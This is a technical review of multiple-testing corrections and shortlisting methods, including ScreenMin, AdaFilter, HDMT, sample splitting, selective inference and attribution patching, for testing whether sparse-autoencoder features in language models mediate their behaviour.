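The 2019 paper compares ScreenMin with Bonferroni on 50 simulated candidates, using the default threshold and 10,000 datasets for each setting. A weak link is one that an uncorrected test at 0.05 detects 80% of the time, and a strong link is one that it detects 99% of the time. These are the percentages of true mediators that Djordjilović and colleagues detected:

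| Candidates with both links | Candidates with one link | Weak, Bonferroni | Weak, ScreenMin | Strong, Bonferroni | Strong, ScreenMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 7.1% | 27.8% | 65.9% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 7.5% | 19.6% | 65.6% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 45 | 7.6% | 15.0% | 65.8% | 68.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 7.5% | 11.9% | 65.6% | 66.1% |

ScreenMin helps most when nearly all the candidates lack both links, because these are the ones it removes. A candidate with only one strong link passes the screen and counts towards the correction just as a mediator does. With five weak mediators among 50 candidates, a Bonferroni correction that used the exact number of true nulls, which a researcher would not normally know, detected only 7.7% of the mediators. Most of ScreenMin's advantage therefore comes from identifying which candidates to discard, and very little from knowing how many to discard.

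Their power formula can be used to estimate roughly the gain at the scale of an SAE. Suppose that 50 of 24,576 features are mediators, that every real link has a signal of 5, and that the shortlist has its average length. Bonferroni would then detect 43% of the mediators. If another 100 features have only one real link, the default threshold raises this to 82% and the adaptive threshold to 89%. With 1,000 such features the figures are 73% and 76%, and with 10,000 they are both 55%. The benefit for a language model therefore depends heavily on how many features either respond to the input or affect the output, but not both.

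The later paper used larger simulations, with 200 or 10,000 candidates. Of these, 5% were mediators, between 0 and 40% had one real link, and the rest had none. Djordjilović and colleagues compared the power of the oracle, adaptive and default thresholds with that of Bonferroni and a rival two-stage method by Sampson and colleagues. When the p-values were independent, every method controlled the FWER. When a mediator's two links were equally strong, the oracle and adaptive thresholds had the most power, with almost no difference between them.

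The default threshold detected the most mediators when the links were unequal, with signals of 3 and 6. Its stricter screen loses almost no mediators, because their strong link gets them through, and the shorter shortlist allows a more lenient test of the weak link. Suppose there are 200 candidates, of which 10 are mediators and 40 have only the weaker link. By the same kind of calculation as before, the default threshold passes about 23 candidates and detects 56% of the mediators, while the adaptive threshold passes about 31 and detects 52%. The oracle threshold also did worse here, because its formula assumed that all real links were equally strong.

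This case may be common in interpretability, where one link can be much easier to detect than the other. But the default threshold isn't guaranteed to keep the familywise error rate at or below α in finite samples, so a researcher who used it would accept a slightly higher error rate in exchange for a few percentage points of power.

Djordjilović and colleagues also ran simulations with positive correlations of 0.3 or 0.8 between the candidates' test statistics. The FWER stayed below 5%, and all the methods became more conservative, especially at 0.8. With 10,000 candidates, power was higher than under independence when no candidate had just one link, but they report that it fell quickly as the share of one-link candidates grew, reaching zero at 40%.

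That collapse is hard to reconcile with the rest of the set-up. Correlation between candidates doesn't change the probability that any particular mediator passes a Bonferroni test. With 10,000 candidates and a signal of 4, each link passes 34% of the time, so both pass at least 11% of the time. The default and adaptive versions of ScreenMin reject everything Bonferroni rejects, so their average power should not fall below 11% at any correlation. The reported zero may be an error in the simulation or the plot, or the result of a detail the paper doesn't describe, so it isn't good evidence that correlation destroys ScreenMin's power.

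Wang and colleagues tested AdaFilter on 10,000 hypotheses with a correlation of 0.5 within blocks of 100 or 1,000. Some settings had more than two studies, and the target was an average of at most one false finding, which is more lenient than a 5% FWER. Bonferroni found about 15% of the true signals. AdaFilter found 29% when 80% of the hypotheses had no effect in any study, and 38% when 98% had none. The average number of false findings was between 0.2 and 0.8, so errors stayed within the target under this kind of correlation.

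### What the method found in real data

Djordjilović and colleagues take their main example from the Navy Colorectal Adenoma study. An adenoma is a growth that can develop into colon cancer, and eating fish might protect against it. The data covered 149 metabolites (small molecules in the blood) in 129 people with an adenoma and 129 without. The researchers tested whether each metabolite was associated with fish intake, and whether it was associated with adenoma given fish intake. Both tests adjusted for age, gender, smoking and body mass index.

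| | Default | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Screening threshold | 0.00034 | 0.0022 |
| Metabolites that passed | 13 | 22 |
| Testing threshold | 0.0038 | 0.0022 |
| Smallest larger p-value | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Mediators found | 0 | 0 |

The larger of the two p-values was lowest for two metabolites, 2-aminobutyrate and DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid found in fish. For DHA, the default version gives an adjusted p-value of 13 × 0.0083, or about 0.11. The adaptive version gives about 0.18, and plain Bonferroni gives 1. An earlier analysis by another method had also picked out DHA as the most likely mediator, with an adjusted p-value of 0.06.

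For 19 of the 22 metabolites that passed the adaptive screen, the smaller p-value was for the link to adenoma. There was little evidence that fish intake was associated with any metabolite or that it affected the risk of adenoma (p = 0.07), so there may have been no effect to mediate. When Djordjilović and colleagues relaxed the criterion to allow one false finding on average, the threshold rose to 0.022 and they rejected four null hypotheses, including those for DHA and 2-aminobutyrate.

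In their 2019 paper, Djordjilović and colleagues tested 72 genes in 125 pairs of women. In each pair, one woman later developed lung cancer. Seven genes passed the screen, all because of strong associations between smoking and DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA). The p-values for the other link, from methylation to cancer, were all above 0.3, so the test again identified no mediators.

The method did identify two genetic variants in a study of maize yields, where the two "links" were a variant's associations with yield in one place in Germany and one in Hungary. Only five of the 36,624 variants passed the default screening threshold of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, and none of those five passed the test. The adaptive threshold was 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 600 times higher, and the two variants identified with it had adjusted p-values of 0.022 and 0.035. Both had moderately strong associations with yield in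 the two places, but none of these associations was strong enough to pass the default screen. The analysis was only an illustration, since it used two trials from a much larger set.

### Screening each link with the other

The rival method in these simulations has a separate threshold for each link. Sampson, Boca and colleagues, in *FWER and FDR control when testing multiple mediators*, published it in 2018, adapting a procedure that Bogomolov and Heller had designed for comparing two studies. In its most powerful form, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the researcher looks for thresholds γ₁ and γ₂ such that

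γ₁ × (number of features with p₂ ≤ γ₂) ≈ α/2

γ₂ × (number of features with p₁ ≤ γ₁) ≈ α/2,

and rejects the union null for a feature if p₁ is at most γ₁ and p₂ is at most γ₂. The features that seem to affect the output determine how strict the test of the input link must be, and the other way round. Each half of α covers the features in which one particular link is absent. If the two thresholds come out about equal, the result is close to AdaFilter's. AdaFilter is then slightly more lenient, because it counts a feature with two small p-values only once.

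Separate thresholds are useful when one link is much stronger than the other. In the simulations with unequal links, Sampson and colleagues' method kept the same power as the share of one-link candidates grew. This is probably because these candidates had only the weaker link, so they tightened only the threshold for the stronger link, which that link could easily meet. The method was more conservative than ScreenMin in the worst-case simulations, where its FWER was between 2.0% and 2.5%. However, Djordjilović and colleagues ran the version with fixed default selection thresholds, which can have less power than the adaptive version.

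### Estimating the mix of null states

A researcher can also avoid screening altogether and estimate how many candidates are in each null state. Dai, Stanford and LeBlanc (2022), in *A Multiple-Testing Procedure for High-Dimensional Mediation Hypotheses*, developed a method of this kind called HDMT. Let π₁₀ be the proportion of candidates with only the first link, π₀₁ the proportion with only the second, and π₀₀ the proportion with neither. Lin (2026), in *Benchmarking high-dimensional mediation methods in epigenome-wide studies*, gives the formula for the probability that a candidate is null and its larger p-value is at most t:

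π₁₀ × t × F₁(t) + π₀₁ × t × F₂(t) + π₀₀ × t².

F₁ and F₂ are the power of the tests for the two links. HDMT estimates F₁, F₂ and the three proportions from the p-values. In large samples F₁ and F₂ approach 1, and the formula becomes (π₁₀ + π₀₁)t + π₀₀t². The software package, *A Multiple Testing Procedure for High-Dimensional Mediation Hypotheses*, can calculate a cut-off for either the FWER or the FDR.

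HDMT and AdaFilter can lead to nearly the same threshold. Suppose that 1% of 24,576 features have one very strong link and the rest have none. If the proportions are known exactly, HDMT's formula gives an expected 0.05 false findings at a threshold of about 2.00 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 100 times the Bonferroni threshold. AdaFilter's adaptive threshold for the same features is about 1.96 × 10⁻⁴. The two differ only because a feature with no links has two chances to pass AdaFilter's screen, so AdaFilter uses 2π₀₀t² where HDMT uses π₀₀t². The count |S(c)| thus adjusts AdaFilter's threshold much as the estimated proportions adjust HDMT's.

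AdaFilter's bound holds for any mixture of null states and any signal strength, provided that the p-values are independent. HDMT's threshold, however, depends on the accuracy of its estimates, and it will be too lenient if HDMT underestimates the proportion of one-link features. With 24,576 features, even an error of one percentage point in that proportion amounts to about 246 features.

Lin compared four methods on simulated data with 1,000 or 5,000 DNA sites and 300 or 600 subjects. One method used HDMT to choose candidates and then stepwise regression to select among them jointly. It was more sensitive than the other three but controlled false discoveries less well, particularly when the links to the outcome were weak and the mediators were strongly correlated. The regression step could also have added errors, so this comparison doesn't isolate HDMT's contribution. Lin also cites a recent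 simulation study in which HDMT alone performed well across a range of settings.

Another method in the comparison, HIMA2, starts with a cruder screen. It ranks the candidates by the estimated product of the two links and keeps the top 2N/log N, rounded up, where N is the number of subjects. With 300 subjects it keeps 106 candidates, whether it started with 1,000 or 5,000. It then estimates the remaining links jointly and uses HDMT's mixture to control the FDR. Lin found that HIMA2 generally controlled false discoveries, but allowed somewhat too many when there were many candidates per subject and the mediators' errors were independent.

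*Powerful large scale inference in high dimensional mediation analysis* (2026) extends the mixture approach with a method called MLFDR, which puts a general prior distribution on the sizes of the two links rather than working only with p-values. It then estimates how likely each candidate is to be null given its data. MLFDR controls the FDR in large samples, and an extension allows for unmeasured variables that affect both the mediator and the outcome.

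None of these mixtures accounts for one mediator acting through another, which is normal in a network with many layers. Djordjilović and colleagues describe a method by Shi and Li that does. It assumes that the mediators form a directed graph without loops and tests whether any path from exposure to outcome runs through a given mediator, including paths that also pass through other mediators. Shi and Li combined their test with a ScreenMin-type screen, which increased its power considerably, but the error guarantee is again asymptotic.

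## When may a shortlist be tested as if nothing had been screened out?

ScreenMin needs two p-values for every feature, but activation patching gives only one, so a researcher who uses patching has to shortlist features in some other way and can't simply use the p-values from the test itself. Suppose the researcher patches all 24,576 features of an SAE, keeps the 20 with the smallest p-values, and corrects only for those 20, which sets the threshold at 0.0025. If no feature has any effect, about 61 p-values will fall below that threshold by chance. If the tests are also independent, all 20 shortlisted features will almost certainly pass, and all of them will be false findings.

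Using the same data to choose a question and to answer it is called double dipping. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, trace warnings about it back to the 1940s and report that it is still common. Even a mild screen inflates the error rate. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, imagine scientists who test an effect only if its estimate is more than one standard error from zero. The usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors wrongly rejects 16% of the true nulls that are tested, and it must rise to 2.41 to bring that down to 5%.

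Correcting only for the shortlist S is valid if, whatever S turns out to be, the p-value of each true null on it is at or below any threshold t with probability at most t. This means that a null feature's place on the shortlist must carry no information about its p-value. The Bonferroni proof then works with the shortlist's length, |S|, in place of m, and the probability of any false finding, given S, is at most |S| × α/|S| = α. Features off the shortlist aren't tested, so they can't become false findings. Since the bound holds for every possible shortlist, it also holds on average, so the FWER is at most α.

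### Filters that are independent of the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether each SAE feature is more active on the original or the altered prompts. For one feature, let A and B be its average activity on the two sets, each measured in standard errors. If the feature is null, we treat A and B as independent normal variables with mean zero. The test uses the difference, A − B.

Keeping features with a large sum, A + B, is safe because the sum is independent of the difference, A − B. The two are jointly normal, and their covariance is Var(A) − Var(B), which is zero. Keeping features for which either A or B is large is not safe, because if A exceeds 2 by luck, B is probably near zero and the difference is probably large too. If the filter requires the larger average to exceed 2, a test of the difference at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference in about 35% of the null features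 that pass.

Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, give both kinds of example for gene data. They prove that if a gene is null and its measurements are independent draws from one normal distribution, then its overall mean or overall variance, calculated without using the group labels, is independent of the usual t-test. If the measurements aren't normal, the researcher can use a rank test instead. Under the null, every assignment of group labels to the measured values is equally likely, so a filter that uses only the values gives no information about which ranks fall in each group.

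Ignoring the labels isn't always enough, though. In another of their examples, an analyst sorts the samples into two clusters without looking at the labels, keeps the genes that differ most between the clusters, and tests those genes for a difference between the real groups. If some genes differ strongly between the groups, the clusters will match the groups almost exactly. The filter then repeats the test, so the null genes that get through are those with small p-values.

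van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010), in *Filtering, FDR and power*, state the condition in terms of p-values: a filter biases the correction unless it removes null features with equal probability across the whole range of p-values. A researcher might try to check this by shuffling the group labels, which makes every feature null, and seeing whether the surviving p-values are still uniform. The check would catch the filter on the larger average, but it would miss the clustering problem, because clusters match the groups only when some features have real effects.

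A valid filter doesn't necessarily increase power. Bourgon and colleagues compared 12,625 genes between two groups totalling 79 leukaemia patients, while controlling the FDR. Discarding the genes with the lowest overall variance increased the number of discoveries by up to 50%. Discarding half the genes at random cut the number of discoveries by about half, since the smaller correction didn't make up for the lost genes. Filtering on the overall mean was also harmful once it removed more than a quarter of the genes. A useful filter must be independent of the test statistic for null features but correlated with it for features with real effects.

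The same idea works for patching, although Bourgon and colleagues don't discuss it. Let d_j again be the change in logit difference from patching a feature on prompt j. Suppose that under the null hypothesis, a change of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative. The sizes then don't help predict the signs, so the researcher can keep the features with the largest average size of d_j, ignoring signs, and then test whether one sign is more common than the other. This reduces the multiple-testing correction but not the computation, since the filter needs patching results for every feature. The null hypothesis is narrower than "d_j averages zero". A feature that slightly lowers the logit difference on most prompts and raises it a lot on a few can average zero and still be rejected by the sign test.

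Even independence for each feature does not guarantee the condition in the proof, which concerns the whole shortlist. ScreenMin's smaller p-value is a filter of this kind for features with one strong link, and it has the same problem. With a fixed cut-off, the bound on false findings depends on the expected length of the shortlist, but the researcher knows only the actual length. Bourgon and colleagues argue that the two will be close when there are many hypotheses, but that is less certain if the features' scores rise and fall together.

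### Screening on some prompts and testing on others

A researcher who chooses the shortlist on one set of prompts and tests it on another does not need an independent filter. Once the shortlist is fixed, the p-values from the second set can be treated as if the researcher had named those features in advance. The screen can be any algorithm, or a hunch. The features can depend on one another in any way, because Boole's inequality holds under any dependence, but the two sets of prompts must be independent of each other.

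*High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2007) developed this approach for regressions with more variables than observations and called it "screen and clean". The method splits the data into three parts. It uses the first to produce a series of candidate models, the second to choose one by cross-validation, and the third to test the variables in the chosen model, with a Bonferroni correction for those variables alone.

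They also considered using the second part both to choose the model and to test it, but the only cut-off they could prove safe was one they called "hopelessly large". For up to 20 variables out of 24,576, with 300 observations in each part, their formula requires a t-statistic of over 700, whereas about 3 is enough with fresh data. A two-way split did work in their simulations, with all the choosing, including the cross-validation, done on one half of the data and the testing on the other. Compared with the three-way split, this raised the average power from 62% to 91% with 100 variables and from 17% to 57% with 1,000.

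In regression, the screen must also keep every variable that has a real effect. If it drops one, a null variable correlated with it can pick up its effect and pass the test. Wasserman and Roeder simulated a case with two strong effects in opposite directions, on variables so correlated that the effects nearly cancelled out and were easy to miss. With the three-way split and a 5% target, the rate of false findings was between 14% and 29%, depending on the screening method. Patching and ablation don't have this problem when the researcher intervenes on one feature at a time, because the result for a feature doesn't depend on which others are on the shortlist. If the screen drops a real feature, the researcher misses that feature, but the omission doesn't cause a false finding.

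The outcome of a single split depends partly on luck. Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call it a "p-value lottery", because a different random split can give a very different result. Their remedy is to repeat the procedure:

1. Split the data at random into two halves, and choose a shortlist on the first.
2. Test the shortlist on the second half, and multiply each p-value by the length of the shortlist, up to a maximum of 1.
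3. Give every feature that missed the shortlist a p-value of 1.
4. Do this many times (they used 50 splits), and take twice the median of each feature's adjusted p-values as its final p-value.

The proof holds even though the splits overlap and their results are far from independent. Twice the median of a feature's adjusted p-values is at most α only if at least half of those p-values are at most α/2. In any one split, the expected number of null features with an adjusted p-value that small is at most α/2. By Markov's inequality, the expected number of null features with adjusted p-values that small in at least half the splits is at most (α/2)/(1/2) = α.

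With this rule, a feature that makes the shortlist in fewer than half the splits can never be a finding. Meinshausen and colleagues therefore recommend a version that searches over other quantiles as well as the median and multiplies the result by about 4 to correct for the search. A feature can then qualify if its adjusted p-values are below about 0.0006 in as few as 5% of the splits. In their simulations, repeated splitting made far fewer false findings than a single split and usually slightly more true ones. The single split's error rate often exceeded its 5% target, probably because the screen sometimes dropped a real variable. When they looked for the DNA sequence to which a protein binds, using 287 DNA segments and 195 candidate sequences, repeated splitting identified one candidate and a single split identified none.

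Splitting the data is difficult in medicine because patients are scarce. An interpretability researcher can often generate a second set of prompts, so the main constraint is the computation needed to run them.

### Correcting for every feature that could have been tested

A researcher can safely screen and test on the same prompts by keeping the Bonferroni threshold for the whole family, α/m, where m includes the screened-out features. Every feature that passes the test has a p-value of at most α/m, so Bonferroni would also have found it without screening, which means that screening can't add false findings.

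This whole-family correction works for any screen, even one that selects features using the same p-values that are later tested, and under any dependence among the features. Each p-value must be valid on its own, and m must include every candidate the researcher considered. A researcher who looks through all twelve of GPT-2 small's SAEs before settling on a layer has 294,912 candidates, not just the 24,576 in the chosen layer's SAE. Holm's procedure also works if the researcher enters a p-value of 1 for every untested feature, since raising a p-value can't make it invalid.

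The screen then saves computation but does not relax the correction. Patching 20 features on 300 prompts takes 6,000 model runs, compared with over seven million for a whole SAE, but each of the 20 features still needs a p-value below 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. In return, the researcher can test on all the prompts.

Geneticists have compared this trade-off with sample splitting. When measuring hundreds of thousands of genetic markers was expensive, they often measured all the markers in some subjects and only the most promising ones in the rest. The standard analysis treated the second stage as a replication, using only its data and correcting only for the markers that reached it. Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, showed that combining the data from both stages is better, even though the threshold must then be much stricter. *Methodological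 Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that the joint analysis does better because it uses the strength of a marker's first-stage result, whereas a replication uses only the fact that the marker passed.

*Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* applies the joint method to 3,205 genes, with two datasets of equal size and a first-stage threshold of 0.01. About 32 null genes would pass the first stage by chance. A replication test, which uses half the data, would therefore need a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. A joint test, which uses all the data, needs one below 0.05/3,205, or about 0.000016. By a normal approximation, an effect that the joint test detects 80% of the time has a 69% chance of passing the replication test. These figures don't count the real effects that either design loses at the first stage.

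Testing the pooled data at the lenient threshold of 0.0016 would be a mistake. If all 3,205 genes were null, about two would pass both the first stage and the pooled test on average. This is a less extreme form of the double-dipping error, since half of the data in the final test helped to choose the genes.

Joint analysis helps an interpretability researcher only if the first stage is the same test on fewer prompts. For example, a researcher could patch every feature on 20 prompts, drop the unpromising ones, patch the rest on 280 more, and test those remaining features on all 300 prompts at α/m. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* compares designs like this to clinical trials that can stop early for futility. If the first stage uses a different kind of score, such as a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect, its results can't be pooled with those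 of the second stage.

### Adjusting the test for the way the shortlist was chosen

A whole-family correction limits the error rate averaged over all the shortlists that might have arisen, but not necessarily the error rate for a particular one. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a set of candidates in which one had a true effect of 4 and the rest had none, and calculated a Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence interval for whichever candidate came out highest. The interval contained that candidate's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when a candidate with no true effect came out highest.

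Selective inference gives the stronger guarantee. It controls the selective error rate, which Fithian and colleagues define as the probability of rejecting a true null, given that the researcher chose to test it. To do this, the researcher compares the result with what chance would produce only among datasets that would have led to the same choice. This comparison gives the cut-off of 2.41 in their example.

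Selective error control is neither weaker nor stronger than control of the FWER. With 20 independent true nulls on a shortlist, each tested at a selective error rate of 5%, the probability of at least one false finding is 64%. To limit the FWER as well, the researcher has to divide α by the length of the shortlist.

Adjusting for selection on the same p-values cancels the benefit of testing a shorter list. Suppose the shortlist contains the 20 smallest of 24,576 independent p-values, and let q be the 21st smallest. The p-value of a null feature on the shortlist is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and q, so the adjusted p-value is p/q, and a feature is a finding if p is at most 0.0025 × q. When every feature is null, q is typically about 0.00085, which gives a threshold of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, almost the same as Bonferroni's 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole family. If more than 20 features have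 strong effects, q is much smaller and the threshold is stricter still.

Selective inference is more useful when the screen uses only part of the data. Ordinary sample splitting then ignores that part when testing, although choosing the shortlist used only a little of the information in it. Fithian and colleagues propose data carving, which chooses the shortlist on the first part and tests it on all the data, adjusting only for how the shortlist was chosen. They prove that, under general conditions, there is always a valid test at least as powerful as the one based on splitting, and sometimes more powerful.

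They compared the two methods in simulated regressions with 100 observations and 200 variables, seven of which had real effects. They screened with the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. Power here is the chance of detecting a real effect, given that all seven passed the screen.

| Observations used for screening | All seven pass the screen | Power with splitting | Power with carving |
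|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 93% | 99% |
| 75 | 68% | 47% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | – | 80% |

When 75 of the 100 observations are used for screening, splitting leaves only 25 for the test and misses about half of the real effects, while carving misses almost none. When the screen uses all 100, the test can use only the information left over from selection, which can be very little. The confidence interval for a feature that barely made the shortlist can then be extremely wide.

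Selective inference and carving both require the distribution of the test statistic among datasets that would have produced the same choice, which can be hard to find. For a simple cut-off, this is a normal distribution with part of it removed. For the lasso, the datasets that select a given set of s variables form up to 2^s separate regions with flat sides, which statisticians can describe exactly. They usually also condition on the sign of each coefficient, which leaves one region but reduces power somewhat. Neufeld and colleagues note that each new selection method generally needs its own derivation. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020), for example, develops carving for the lasso in linear regression and then extends it to logistic regression.

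A screen that runs through a language model has no such description. Each feature's score may depend on millions of nonlinear operations, so nobody can write down which sets of prompts would have put a given feature on the shortlist. The researcher could instead simulate datasets in which the feature has no effect, rerun the screen on each, and keep those in which the feature makes the shortlist. But a null feature makes a shortlist of 20 out of 24,576 only about once in 1,229 attempts, and an adjusted p-value of 0.0025 requires at least 399 kept datasets, so each feature would need almost half a million runs of the screen. More efficient sampling could reduce that number, but the researcher would still need a realistic model of the data in which the feature has no effect and everything else stays the same.

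Simulation also requires a screen that a computer can repeat. If a researcher read the features' labels and picked the ones that looked interesting, there is no procedure to rerun. The practical choices are then to test the chosen features on new prompts or to correct for the whole family.

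## How do interpretability researchers shortlist features, and what do the shortlists miss?

Either testing on new prompts or correcting for the whole family of features controls the error rate, whatever screen produced the shortlist. The choice of screen therefore mainly affects power, because later tests cannot detect a mediator that the screen dropped. Some screens only record how active each feature is, while others use gradients to estimate the effect of changing it.

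### Screens based on activity

The simplest screen ranks features by their average activity on the task's prompts. One forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) per prompt gives every feature's activity, but features that are active on almost any text tend to rank highly. Researchers therefore often compare two conditions, such as prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong, and rank features by the difference. They can also fit a probe, a simple regression that predicts the output from a feature's activity, and rank features by their coefficients.

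All of these measure association, so a feature can rank first even if ablating it doesn't correct the errors, as the "cryptographic keys" feature did in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit. Its average activity was 10.28 on the 61 IOI prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong and 0.18 on the 239 it got right. But 42 of the 61 failures contained the phrase "the keys", so any feature that responded to that phrase was associated with failure. When they left out the prompts about keys, the number of features that passed Holm's procedure fell from 146 to 5. Some of that fall is due to lost statistical power, since only 19 failures remained.

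The ablation doesn't rule out every causal role. Accuracy is a coarse measure, so the feature may still have a small effect. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that the cause could also lie in several features together or in an earlier layer.

When the prompts were regenerated with four new random seeds, the "cryptographic keys" feature no longer ranked first, although the model failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts with all five seeds. The features that replaced it had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, with almost the same effect sizes, so the changes in rank were mostly among nearly tied features. Even so, a researcher who followed up only the top feature would have missed "cryptographic keys" in four of the five runs.

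Holm's guarantee covered only association, so it is possible that none of the 146 features has a causal effect.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching for every feature at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the formula for one pair of prompts:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂L/∂a

Here a is the feature's value on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the altered prompt, and L is the output score, such as the logit difference. The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes with the feature's value, measured at a. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant from a to a′. If a feature falls from 4 to 1, and the logit difference rises by 0.2 per unit of activity, the estimated effect is −0.6.

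The gradients come from a backward pass, the calculation used in training to find how the output depends on each internal value. One backward pass covers all the features, so each pair of prompts needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. For 300 pairs that makes 900 passes, compared with over seven million to patch every feature of one SAE. The difference grows with model size. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations on a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

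The first factor in the formula corresponds to the input's effect on the feature and the second to the feature's effect on the output, which are the two links in a mediation claim. The formula multiplies them on each prompt before averaging, so a feature that responds to the input on some prompts and affects the output only on others gets a score of zero, as it does with patching.

Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates so that positive and negative effects don't cancel across prompts. A feature that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half then scores highly, although a test of its average effect would find no effect.

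### Saturation, cancellation and AtP*

Kramár and colleagues recommend patching components one by one, from the highest estimated effect to the lowest, to check each estimate. This exposes false positives but misses real mediators with low estimates. They found two common reasons for these misses.

Saturated attention is one case where a gradient-based shortlist can miss a feature. An attention head converts its scores for earlier words into weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is close to 1, a small change in the score barely moves it, so the gradient is almost zero even if a patch would change the weight a lot. Suppose the weight follows the curve 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and a patch lowers the score s from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at s = 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is −8 × 0.0025 = −0.02, more than 40 times too small.

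The linear approximation can also underestimate a feature's total effect when the feature affects the output directly and through later layers in opposite directions, so that the two effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the effect through later layers is −0.95, which leaves a total of 0.05. If the approximation overstates the size of the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small.

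Their improved version, AtP*, handles saturation by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes afterwards. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. If a later layer was cancelling a feature's direct effect, blocking that layer reveals the effect. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative they tried, and AtP* found some that the basic version missed. Cancellation tended to depend on the prompt, so the layer-by-layer correction helped less when they averaged over many prompts. The tests covered neurons and parts of attention heads, but not SAE features.

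Kramár and colleagues also give a way to bound the largest effect that the shortlist has missed. The researcher sets aside the top-scoring components, patches random subsets of the rest, and compares the average effect of the subsets that include each remaining component with that of the subsets that don't. The null hypothesis is that at least one of these components has an effect of size θ or more, which reverses the usual null. Rejecting it means ruling out an effect that large for every component, so the overall p-value is the largest of the individual ones, with no correction for their number. This is the intersection-union test again, with thousands of hypotheses instead of two. The smallest θ that the test rejects is an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect. The bound assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up, which may fail if the components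 interact.

### Methods since AtP*

AtP* fixes two specific failures, while newer methods change the approximation more generally. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses two of these newer methods. The first, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the altered and original inputs, so a flat region at one end distorts the estimate less. Each point requires extra passes through the model.

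The other method, relevance patching, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing the output score among the components that produced it. Some of these rules treat quantities such as attention weights as constants. On 100 pairs of IOI prompts, the correlation between each method's scores and the results of patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching, measured on the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which contain its neurons. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to). These components are much larger than single neurons or SAE features, and patching them can cause a bigger, less linear change.

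Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends in response to a patch. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

corrected effect = δ × gradient + ½ × δ² × curvature,

where δ = a′ − a. (For a component with several values, the curvature is a matrix.) On the IOI task in GPT-2, one attention head had the seventh-largest effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a shortlist of 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th. It needs separate calculations for each component, so Zhang and Wang apply it only where the curvature term is large compared with the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, their recommended cut-off caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

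The correction can also overshoot. For the five most important heads on the IOI task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error from 22% to 47%, while dividing the patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. Zhang and Wang's main comparison omits AtP* and relevance patching, so it doesn't establish which of these methods is best.

Using more prompts doesn't necessarily stop attribution patching from missing mediators. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that its error for a given component tends to be similar across prompts of a task, so a mediator whose effect it underestimates on one set of prompts will probably get a low score on the next set too. They correct this by patching every component on a few prompts, calculating the average error for each component and adding it to later estimates. On a fact-completion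 task, this cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%.

Gradients have another problem when researchers use them to trace how one SAE's features affect another's. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero. According to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), ablating one feature changed which later features were active in 74% to 89% of cases on five public pairs of such SAEs. Standard attribution graphs assume that the same features stay active. Estimating a feature's effect on the model's final output avoids this problem because it needs only one SAE.

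### How well the screens predict interventions

Suppose two features are always equally active on natural prompts, and the output depends only on the second. If the output depended only on the first instead, every activity and output on those prompts would be the same. Correlations, significance tests and probe coefficients therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases, but ablating the first feature would have no effect if the output depends only on the second, and possibly a large effect if it depends only on the first.

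Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention pushes the activations in a direction in which they don't vary across natural prompts, observations alone are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign, unless the researcher has some other reason to rule out most of the ways the output might depend on the activations. Gradients supply the missing information because they measure how the output responds to changes that never occur naturally.

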